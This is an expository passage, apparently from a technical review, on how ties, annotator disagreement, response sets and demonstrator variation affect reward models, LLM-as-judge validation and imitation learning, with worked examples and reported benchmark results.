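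They report a much larger improvement in the severity of errors. On RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which one reply is better, a plain Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 pairs and the ordinal model misranked 282. In those pairs, the worse reply scored higher by an average of 3.827 with the plain model and 0.501 with the ordinal one. The fall in the number of errors is real on this benchmark, but the average margins are hard to compare because halving every reward would halve the margin without correcting any errors. The ordinal model's training penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps its rewards small, while the standard Bradley–Terry loss has no such penalty. Dividing each margin by the model's typical reward gap would make the comparison fairer.

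The researchers also corrupted the training labels of one ordinal model. Under "random" noise, an affected label became one of the seven levels at random. Under "shift" noise, it moved one level up or down with equal probability, unless it was already at the end of the scale. The models then took the RewardBench test again:

| Share of labels affected | Random noise | Shift noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
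| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

According to the paper, performance with 25% random noise matches performance with clean labels. The two were almost identical on RM-Bench (65.5% and 65.4%), but performance with noise was about four points lower on RewardBench. Shifting all the labels gave a better result than shifting three quarters of them, which suggests that differences of about four points can arise by chance.

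The shift test is mild because it never reverses a preference. Moving a label by one level can turn "slightly better" into "equal", but not into "slightly worse". The paper calls this noise systematic and compares it to annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate the strength of their preferences. However, upward and downward shifts were equally likely and largely cancel out, whereas one annotator's consistent errors would not. When the shift affected every label, each "equal" became a slight preference in a random direction, much as it would under forced choice, and the benchmark score did not fall. This supports the view that random tie-breaking does little damage in a large dataset, though a shared habit of breaking ties one way could still do harm.

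### Leaving tied pairs out

Dropping the tied pairs is simpler than modelling them. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, found that dropping them improved performance in four simulated robot tasks. For each task, they asked Google's Gemini model to compare 10,000 pairs of clips, showing it three frames from each, and let it answer that the clips were equally good. They then trained a policy directly on the labels, with and without the "equal" ones.

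| Task | Share of "equal" labels | Success with them | Success without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 3% | 80.0 ± 2.8% | 82.1 ± 4.5% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 11% | 62.0 ± 4.5% | 65.5 ± 7.1% |
| Slide a plate to a goal | 36% | 51.1 ± 3.3% | 56.3 ± 4.9% |
| Open a safe door | 10% | 69.5 ± 7.7% | 70.9 ± 6.7% |

The policy did better without the "equal" labels in every task, and it gained most in the task that had the most of them. But the gains were only one to five points, with four training runs per condition and overlapping error ranges. Luu and colleagues conclude that ambiguous labels create uncertainty that hinders learning. The cause may also be that the training method counts an "equal" label as half a preference for each clip, which pulls the policy's probabilities for the two clips together. Two failures can be labeled "equal" just as two successes can, so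 the label doesn't show whether either clip is worth imitating. The experiment gives some reason to drop ties instead of splitting them, but it did not include a Rao–Kupper or Davidson model.

The labels also came from a machine that was given only three frames from each clip and could easily miss a difference, so it may have labeled many pairs "equal" when one clip was better. A person's statement that Left and Up are equally good contains more information, and leaving it out of the training data removes evidence that the two actions should get equal rewards.

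### Testing reward models on questions with several right answers

These remedies all concern how labels are collected and used. One can also check the finished reward model for false preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this in Ties, one of six domains in a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In the other five domains, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Ties has 102 prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The researchers wrote these prompts themselves, with some help from AI models, and checked the answers by hand.

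The Ties score combines two tests. For accuracy, every right answer must score higher than every wrong one. For spread, the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. The example below measures the gap between right and wrong answers strictly, from the lowest-scoring right answer to the highest-scoring wrong one.

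| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red (right) | 9 | 5.2 |
| Green (right) | 6 | 5.0 |
| Indigo (right) | 3 | 4.9 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2 | 2.0 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 1 | 2.9 |
| Spread among right answers | 6 | 0.3 |

Both models pass on accuracy, but Model 1 fails on spread. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its scores imply that people would choose red over indigo 99.8% of the time but indigo over brown only 73% of the time. A policy trained on Model 1 would gain six points by replacing "indigo" with "red" and only one by replacing "brown" with "indigo". Malik and colleagues want the incentive to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one to be larger than the incentive to switch between correct answers. The spread test also avoids the problem with average error margins, because multiplying all of a model's rewards by the same number scales both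 gaps by the same factor.

The published results include dedicated reward models and general language models acting as judges:

| Model | Average over six domains | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

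The Skywork model has the best average but is about nine points behind the leaders on Ties, so picking the right reply from four is a different skill from scoring right answers alike. With only 102 prompts, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The general language models in these results date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 evaluated models and lists the benchmark as not saturated.

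Coarse ratings may help some judges on this test. Malik and colleagues had language models rate replies from 1 to 10, and the models often gave several replies the same rating. A judge that gives every right answer 10 and every wrong answer 1 passes easily, because its ratings of the right answers don't vary. Equal ratings are correct for colours of the rainbow, but the same judge might miss small, real differences between longer replies. The Ties prompts can't test for this, because their right answers are meant to be equally good.

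## Agreement between annotators

Researchers often have no reference answer to score feedback against, so they give the same items to several annotators and measure how often the annotators agree. High agreement can be a sign of good labels. But when several answers are acceptable, good annotators may choose different ones, and even perfect agreement may come from bad annotators.

### Raw agreement and correction for chance

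Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, but annotators can agree by luck. Two annotators who each approve a random 90% of actions without looking will agree 82% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's κ corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the sum over all labels of the product of the two annotators' rates of using that label. Cohen's κ is 1 when the annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

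Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the annotators' labels were pooled and reassigned at random. Unlike κ in its basic form, α works with any number of annotators and with items that some of them skipped. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 9 against a 10 counts less than a 0 against a 10.

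Both statistics are sensitive to skewed categories. Suppose two annotators approve or reject a learner's actions, and each mislabels 5% of them, independently of the other. Their raw agreement is the same however good the learner is, but κ is not:

| Share of actions that are acceptable | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 76% | 0.61 |
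| 98% | 90.5% | 87% | 0.25 |

The annotators are equally accurate in all three rows, so carelessness does not explain the fall in κ. The low value still reflects a real problem. When 98% of the actions are acceptable, about 72% of each annotator's rejections are wrong, so the labels are a poor guide to which actions are bad.

For comparison labels, the agreement rate also depends on how the researcher counts ties. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of replies. They choose the same winner for 50 pairs and opposite winners for 10. Both declare a tie on another 10, and only one of them does on the remaining 30. Their agreement is 60% if only identical answers count, 75% if a tie against a winner earns half a point, and 83% if the researcher drops every pair on which anyone declared a tie. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*,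 leave out tie votes when they measure agreement on a pair, because a tie usually expresses uncertainty or indifference rather than opposition. That is sensible for their purpose, but the result is not comparable with a rate that counts ties.

### What the usual argument assumes

Agreement is usually justified as a measure of quality by assuming that each item has one right label and that careful annotators find it, so disagreement shows error. If both assumptions hold, one can calculate the error rate from the agreement rate. Two annotators who choose between two labels and err independently at rate e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 90.5% agreement implies that each errs 5% of the time.

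Annotators can disagree without either being wrong when an item has several acceptable answers. Suppose Left and Up are acceptable in half the states, and Right and Down in the other half. Two annotators each pick an acceptable action at random. Both are always right, but they agree only 50% of the time. Each uses all four labels equally often, so chance agreement is p_e = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and κ = (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33. A researcher who assumed one right action per state, with errors spread evenly over the other three, would calculate from the 50% agreement that each annotator was wrong about 32% of the time.

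Here are four possible pairs of annotators for the same states:

| How the two annotators choose | Acceptable answers | Raw agreement | κ | α | Agreement with own earlier answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the acceptable actions | 100% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| One always names Left or Right, the other Up or Down, whichever is acceptable | 100% | 0% | 0 | −0.33 | 100% |
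| At random from all four actions | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Both name Right where only Left and Up are acceptable, and Left elsewhere | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The pair who are always wrong have the highest κ, because they make the same mistakes. The pair with different favourites are always right, but have the same κ as the pair who ignore the state. For the pair with different favourites, α is lower than κ, because α pools the two annotators' labels before calculating the expected disagreement.

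Shared mistakes can come from unclear instructions or from a common habit, such as favouring the longer of two replies. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose annotators' working conditions as another source. If stress changes what people prefer and annotators on the same project are under the same stress, their labels could all shift in the same direction. Suppose rested annotators choose reply A over reply B 70% of the time and strained ones 40%. If half the labels come from strained annotators, A is chosen in 55% of comparisons, and collecting more labels only makes that estimate more precise. Checking for annotators who disagree with their colleagues would not help, because the colleagues' labels would have shifted too. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most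 public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and less from people who rank replies.

### Telling error from legitimate variation

Asking the same person to label an item again helps to identify stable views. In the table, the annotators with different favourites always repeat their earlier answers, while those who choose at random from all four actions do so only a quarter of the time. But an annotator who chooses at random from the acceptable actions also looks unreliable on this test, despite never being wrong, and one who repeats a mistake gets a perfect score.

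The rate at which people agree with their own earlier labels is a more realistic benchmark for agreement between annotators than 100%. In Yu and colleagues' study of a button-pressing robot, people who rated the same behavior twice as good or bad gave matching ratings only 76.3% of the time. Two people with identical opinions and the same amount of random variation would agree at about that rate. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) studies language models that contradict their own earlier ratings, so switching to automated judges doesn't remove the problem.

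Written reasons can show whether two annotators have interpreted the question differently. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. The answer 1957 refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and, at the time, Singapore. The two dates look like a disagreement about a fact until the annotators explain which event they mean. A reason can also expose a mistake, for instance if someone rejects a reply for omitting a warning that it contains. Reasons take time to write, though, and people sometimes give convincing ones for choices they never made, which is known as choice blindness.

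A more direct method is to ask annotators for response sets, which list every action they consider acceptable. The two annotators who were choosing at random from the acceptable actions would then both answer {Left, Up} or {Right, Down}, and their agreement would rise from 50% to 100%. The pair with different favourites would also agree if each accepted the other's favourite. If they still disagreed, the researcher would know that they held different views about what is acceptable. Annotators could still share a mistake by agreeing on a wrong set.

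### What a forced choice hides

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows what researchers lose by collecting single answers instead of response sets. It studies automated judges, which are language models that rate other systems' outputs in place of people. To choose a judge, researchers usually collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to one label, and pick the model that matches those labels most often.

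Their model of human ratings has three stages. Each annotator has a stable response set, which contains the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully. Slips of attention may change it into a different reported set. If the interface allows only one answer, the annotator then picks an option from the reported set. For each item, let θ* be the distribution of stable response sets among the annotators. A matrix E gives the probability of each slip, and a matrix F gives the probability of picking each option from each reported set. The distribution of forced choices is then

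O = F(Eθ*).

Take a comment that annotators must label "toxic" or "not toxic", and suppose nobody slips, so that E changes nothing. For 20% of annotators only "toxic" is reasonable, for 40% only "not toxic" is, and the remaining 40% find both reasonable and pick one at random. Then

share who answer "toxic" = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4,

share who accept "toxic" = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6.

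The multipliers 1, 0 and 0.5 are a row of F. The acceptance calculation instead uses 1 for every response set that contains "toxic" and 0 for every other set.

The forced choices are not enough to recover the response sets. A 40% share of "toxic" answers could also come from a group in which 40% accept only "toxic" and 60% accept only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many response-set distributions can fit the same forced choices.

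This can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. Suppose they run two models many times on the comment, asking sometimes for one answer and sometimes for all reasonable answers:

| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | Answer "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
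| Judge 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Judge 2 has the same response sets as the annotators but always answers "not toxic" when both options are reasonable. Both judges match the annotators' majority label, "not toxic". If the researchers compare the full distributions of forced choices, Judge 1 looks perfect and Judge 2 looks too lenient. But if a website removes comments that at least half of people would accept as "toxic", the annotators' response sets imply that it should remove this comment, and only Judge 2 would do so.

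Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing acceptance rates instead, by summing the squared differences across all options. By this measure, Judge 2 has an error of 0 and Judge 1 has an error of (0.6 − 0.4)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08. The second term is the squared difference between the shares that accept "not toxic".

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) tests nine language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. The first version of the paper tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human ratings, and found a difference of 34%.

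These figures are maximums, and the loss varied greatly between tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the best Cohen's κ also gave the least biased estimates. On a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

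The experiments also rely on a guess about people, because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets using a parameter β, the probability that someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the worked example, where "toxic" is the positive option, β is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. They could measure β for the models by asking for both forced choices and response sets, and on the fluency task it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. They then tried values of β for people across the range they had found in the models. If people's real β is below about 0.2, the best measure based on forced choices does nearly as well as response sets. The results therefore show how large the loss could be, but its actual size depends on how people answer. The analysis also applies one β to every item in a task, although some comments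 are surely more ambiguous than others.

A forced choice can record a preference that a response set hides, such as when an annotator finds both labels reasonable but leans towards "not toxic". Acceptance rates are the better target for a website that wants to remove anything a reasonable person might call toxic, but forced choices may be better if the website needs the single most fitting label.

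Researchers can add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell annotators exactly when to use it. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both kinds of answer for a small part of it and estimate F from those pairs. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F exactly.

### Acceptable answers lost in aggregation

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants directly which replies were acceptable. They wrote prompts based on discussions from Malaysian websites, mostly on topics where cultural, religious or regional background might affect the answer. Three language models each gave one reply per prompt, and three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not, with a short reason. After the researchers removed faulty and incomplete items, 107 prompts remained.

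On 85 of them (79%), at least two of the three replies were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that a procedure that keeps only the most accepted reply wrongly treats the most popular answer as the only valid one.

The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more replies accepted by a majority is weaker evidence of shared opinion than it seems. Of the 963 individual ratings, 625 (65%) were "acceptable". If each rating had been random, with a 65% chance of being "acceptable", a reply would win a majority about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such replies. The observed share is therefore about what one would expect if the participants had ignored the replies. Their written reasons are better evidence that they considered them. Chua and colleagues describe discarded replies that made sense from a local, practical or cultural point of view.

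Keeping one winner per prompt also made the replies in position A look dominant. They won 57 prompts, against 36 for B and 14 for C, even though B received the most acceptances in total (220, against 212 for A and 193 for C). A's lead may come more from how ties were broken than from the quality of its replies. With only three participants per reply, the top replies often have equal support, and the paper's definition allows any rule for choosing between them. If the weighted coin supplied the ratings and every tie went to the reply listed first, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19.

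Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the study doesn't show how much variety would disappear in training. A reward model trained on acceptance rates could give two accepted replies similar scores. Much of the loss of variety would then depend on how strongly training favored the reply with the slightly higher score.

### Answers that express no stable preference

The arguments so far treat disagreement as a sign that several answers may be acceptable. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators may instead have no preference to report. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People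 give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of answer. A constructed preference is formed on the spot, so it can change with the wording or order of the options. For example, people may choose A over B in a direct comparison but then give B a higher score. A measurement artifact comes from the task, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A genuine preference is stable over time and survives rewording.

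Repeat questions help to separate these cases, but they don't reveal a consistent misreading. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from everyone else. Researchers have to detect this by comparing groups of annotators or by asking people how they understood the criterion. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions, because training separate reward models for annotators who read it differently would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

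The paper also argues that some inconsistent answers are useful. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they may weakly prefer A, and a reward model can reasonably learn from that. The Bradley–Terry model similarly uses inconsistent choices to estimate how close two options are. This interpretation is wrong if the person has no preference, or if the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which reply came first.

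Ghafouri and colleagues measured the effect of inconsistent annotators in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency systematically pushes ratings in a particular direction.

The 18.6% should be compared with a baseline, because removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes. If three out of five annotators call a prompt harmful and the researcher removes two of the five at random, the majority changes 30% of the time. The shift in the mean is harder to attribute to chance if it goes mostly one way, as their conclusion suggests. The remaining labels are still not necessarily more accurate. An annotator who alternates between two ratings because both seem equally reasonable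 is inconsistent but not wrong, and such a filter would remove that person and keep someone who is consistently wrong.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. People get tired, misread replies or click through a task to get paid. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who rates a routine greeting very differently on different occasions, which no difference in values could explain. Easy items like this help identify careless annotators without penalising legitimate variation. Comparisons with a large difference in value also help, because a careful person will almost never choose Down over Left, while someone who clicks at random will do so half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons with clear differences in quality do measure stable preferences.

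### Weighting annotators by reliability

Labels from more careful annotators should count for more. Huang and colleagues apply this idea to language-model preferences, using the approach of Dawid and Skene's 1979 model of crowds. They assume that every comparison has a true but unknown answer, which is a win for one reply, a win for the other or a tie. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that they give each answer when each of the three is true. The algorithm alternates between estimating these matrices and estimating the true answers, as Yamagata and colleagues' method does for C. An annotator's reliability is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers.

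Unlike a single accuracy score, a confusion matrix can represent different kinds of error. For example, one annotator may call a tie whenever the choice is hard, and another may never use the tie button. A method that fits a confusion matrix for each annotator can account for both habits when it estimates the true answer.

It also finds many more ties than a simple vote does. Huang and colleagues used two datasets with several labels per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2:

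| Dataset | Comparisons | Ties with equal weights | Ties with reliability estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 12.3% | 29.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,824 | 11.7% | 31.9% |

Huang and colleagues interpret the increase as ambiguous pairs that equal weighting had forced into a win for one side. They leave these pairs out of training. For the rest, they give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, the weight is

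½ (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1),

where λ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight rises. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote has 0.51. The weight can never fall below 0.5, so the method only partly discounts a contested pair.

Huang and colleagues tested the method by adding it to three ways of training a language model directly on comparisons. With two base models, two datasets and three benchmark scores, this gave 36 results. The score rose in 32 and fell slightly in four, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Many gains were a few points or less. The largest came from one training method that was unstable on these data, so part of the benefit may be that smaller weights make training steadier. The evidence about individual reliability is also weaker for HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and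 colleagues used each label's position in the record in place of the annotator's identity, but one position may combine the work of many people.

A harder problem is that the calculation assumes one true answer per comparison, although Huang and colleagues say they don't mean that one reply is objectively correct. Suppose three annotators always prefer the shorter of two good replies, two always prefer the longer one, and nobody declares a tie. If the algorithm starts from the majority vote, it takes the shorter reply as the true answer every time. It then estimates that the three are always right and the two are always wrong, which gives the two a reliability of zero. Their votes get no weight, so a stable 3–2 difference in taste counts as much as a unanimous vote.

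A tie option won't help if two groups of annotators want different things. To detect such a difference, the researcher would have to check whether the same people disagree in the same direction on every pair, a pattern that random carelessness would almost never produce.

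## Demonstrations that show different good behaviours

People can demonstrate the same task differently without any of them being wrong, but the usual imitation scores treat one person's action as the reference answer.

### Scoring against the recorded action

For tasks with a short list of possible actions, the usual score is the action-match rate, which is the share of recorded states in which a policy chooses the demonstrator's action. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles or the movements of a robot's joints, exact matches are rare. Researchers then use the mean squared action error, the average of

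(policy's action − demonstrator's action)².

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle in the middle of a road. A steering value of −1 takes the car past on the left, +1 takes it past on the right, and 0 takes it into the obstacle. Half of the demonstrators steer −1 and half steer +1, so they all avoid the obstacle.

| Policy | Action-match rate | Mean squared error | Gets past the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
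| Always left (−1) | 50% | 2 | always |
| Left or right at random | 50% | 2 | always |
| Straight ahead (0) | 0% | 1 | never |

A policy that always steers m has an error of 1 + m², which is lowest at m = 0. A network that learns by minimising squared error will therefore crash, even though every demonstration succeeded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the same problem for drones that can pass an obstacle on either side. An uneven split doesn't necessarily help. If 70% of the demonstrators go left, the lowest-error output is −0.4, which may still be too small a turn.

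The averaging comes from the training objective. Behavioural cloning can also use classification, as in the forest-trail drone that Zhang and colleagues describe. A classifier picks from a list of directions, so it does not average two of them into a third.

Scoring a demonstrator against one expert causes a similar problem. If the expert always passes on the left, a demonstrator who passes on the right has a match rate of 0% and a squared error of 4. A demonstrator who drives into the obstacle also has a match rate of 0%, but a squared error of only 1. A better score would be the squared distance to the nearest acceptable action, which is 0 for passing on either side and 1 for hitting the obstacle. This adapts the set-based score to continuous actions. If nobody knows which actions are acceptable, checking whether the demonstrator completed the task is safer than measuring the distance to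 one expert.

### Success, agreement and coverage

Three properties matter in a set of demonstrations: whether they complete the task, whether they agree on the action in a given state, and whether together they cover the states that the learner will reach. The drivers in the example all complete the task but disagree at the obstacle. If they all steered left, they would agree, but the recordings would have no examples from the right-hand side of the road. If they all drove into the obstacle, they would also agree, but they would fail the task.

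An early attempt to formalise agreement and coverage came from Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*. They define good data as data that keep the learner in the kinds of states that the demonstrators visited. For a task of H steps, they prove that

difference between the states visited ≤ (1/H) × Σ (H − t) × D(t), summed over t = 0 to H − 1.

D(t), the action divergence at step t, measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the demonstrators', averaged over the states the learner visits. In a 100-step task, the first step has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 0.01, because an early deviation can affect more of the steps that follow.

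The divergence in this bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(learner's probability / demonstrators' probability) over the learner's actions. At the obstacle, it is 0 for the random policy, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the always-left policy and infinite for driving straight ahead. Unlike squared error, it ranks the crash last. But behavioural cloning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the demonstrators' actions and is infinite for a policy that never goes right. The learner is therefore trained to reproduce both routes, although one would be enough.

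For coverage, Belkhale and colleagues calculate the probability that the learner's next state is close to one in the data. If N demonstrations pass through a state, d numbers describe each state, random disturbances have standard deviation σ, and the learner can cope with a distance of ε in each dimension, their formula is

coverage = 1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N,

where erf is the error function used with normal distributions. With ε = σ and two dimensions, ten demonstrations give a coverage of 96%. With ten dimensions, ten demonstrations give 1.5% and a thousand give 77%. The formula treats the N distances as independent although they all start from the same new state, so it overstates coverage.

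To measure real datasets, the researchers group nearby states and compute the action variance, the average squared difference between each action and its group's mean action. At the obstacle, the action variance is 1, which is also the lowest squared error that a policy with a single answer can reach. They measure state similarity, the opposite of diversity, as the average share of the data in each group.

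Belkhale and colleagues applied these measures to human demonstrations from RoboMimic, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. In the Square task, a robot arm places a square nut on a peg:

| Demonstrators | Success of the trained policy | Action variance | Length in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One proficient person | 58% | 0.073 | 150 |
| "Better" group | 36% | 0.062 | 190 |
| "Okay" group | 12% | 0.099 | 250 |
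| "Worse" group | 2% | 0.061 | 350 |

The group with the lowest action variance produced the worst policy. These people grasped different parts of the nut, and the researchers suspect that a measure taken one step at a time misses such differences. Ranking all four sources by the length of their demonstrations gave the correct order in this task and a second one, although the proficient person also supplied twice as many demonstrations as each group.

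A separate experiment used demonstrations by a program that steered a point around an obstacle. To vary them, it added random disturbances either to the environment or to the program's actions, in amounts that spread the visited states equally. In tests with little noise, policies trained on ten demonstrations with the largest disturbances reached the target 100% of the time if the environment had been disturbed and 88% if the actions had been. The effect of equal coverage therefore depended on whether the actions stayed consistent. But the inconsistent actions were random errors, so the result is weak evidence about demonstrators who choose between two good routes.

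### Compatibility with an existing policy

Agreement between demonstrators matters most when new people add demonstrations to an existing set. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one person moves a robot arm across the table and then down to a nut, while another moves it down and then across. Both routes work, but adding a few demonstrations of the second can spoil a policy that had learned the first.

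Their compatibility score compares a new action a in state s with the action of the existing base policy:

compatibility = 1 − min((base policy's action − a)²/λ, 1) in familiar states,

compatibility = 1 in unfamiliar states.

A state is familiar if five separately trained copies of the base policy give similar actions there. λ sets how different an action must be to count as completely incompatible. In the obstacle example, with a base policy that goes left and λ = 0.4, going right and crashing both score 0. Compatibility is meant to predict whether adding a demonstration will help this particular policy, and the example shows that it is a poor measure of the demonstrator's skill.

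Gandhi and colleagues used the score to guide people as they gave demonstrations. Participants first watched five runs in the base demonstrator's style. A light then showed green or red as they worked, and the program rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of its actions had a compatibility of 0. After a rejection, the program showed participants the worst stretches alongside a similar base demonstration.

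| Task | Base policy | After unguided demonstrations | After guided demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place a round nut (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Slide an egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

In the egg task, the base demonstrator tilted the pan forward, and some unguided participants tilted it sideways. One resulting policy moved both sideways and forward before failing, much like the average of going left and going right at the obstacle. Only four people took part in this task, and all gave their unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Practice cannot explain the smaller gain in the round-nut task, where the researchers randomly assigned 16 people to the two conditions.

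Filtering existing demonstrations with the same score was less reliable. For two of the four people in the hammer task, policies trained on the filtered data succeeded 12% and 4% of the time, well below the base policy's 24.7%, although Gandhi and colleagues conclude that filtering makes performance at least as good as the base policy's. Results also depended on the type of network. With one of those people's unfiltered data, the standard networks succeeded 8% of the time and a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, succeeded 48%. This information may help a policy finish a movement the same way it began.

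The method treats the first demonstrator's style as correct. If the first person pours cereal before milk, the system will guide everyone else to do the same. That is harmless if nobody minds the order, but it would keep people who do from showing their preference.

### Selecting demonstrations

Later methods select which demonstrations to keep from a whole dataset. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that evaluate a demonstration by its own properties from those that evaluate it by its relevance to target data or its effect on a policy.

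Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, base their score on the demonstrations alone. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

H(A) is the entropy of the actions across the whole dataset, which is high when people use many different actions. H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known, which is low when people act predictably in each state. The score is therefore high when demonstrators do different things in different states but the same thing in the same state. The first term prevents someone who always takes the same action from scoring highly just for being predictable.

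To see how this treats good alternatives, add a bend to the road where the only correct action is to go right, and suppose that the bend and the obstacle are equally common in the data:

| At the obstacle | At the bend | H(A) | H(A \| S) | I(S; A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone goes left | Right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half go left, half right | Right | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits |
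| Everyone goes right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone drives straight ahead | Right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The first three groups all drive well, but their scores range from 0 to 1 bit. The fourth group crashes, yet it ties for the highest score. Hejna and colleagues assume that every demonstration succeeds, which rules out the fourth group, but the other three still get different scores.

DemInf uses neural networks to compress states and short sequences of actions, then uses each pair's distance to its neighbours to estimate how much the pair adds to the mutual information. It averages these values over each demonstration instead of discarding individual steps, because some necessary steps, such as closing the gripper, are hard to predict even when a skilled person performs them.

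Policies trained on the filtered data did over 10% better than policies trained on all the data in RoboMimic's Can task, where a robot moves a can between bins. When a real robot learned to put a pen in a cup, training on the half of the data that DemInf chose worked far better than training on a random half, but slightly worse than training on the full set. Hejna and colleagues tested the method mainly on mixtures of skilled and clumsy demonstrations, where unpredictable actions are often mistakes.

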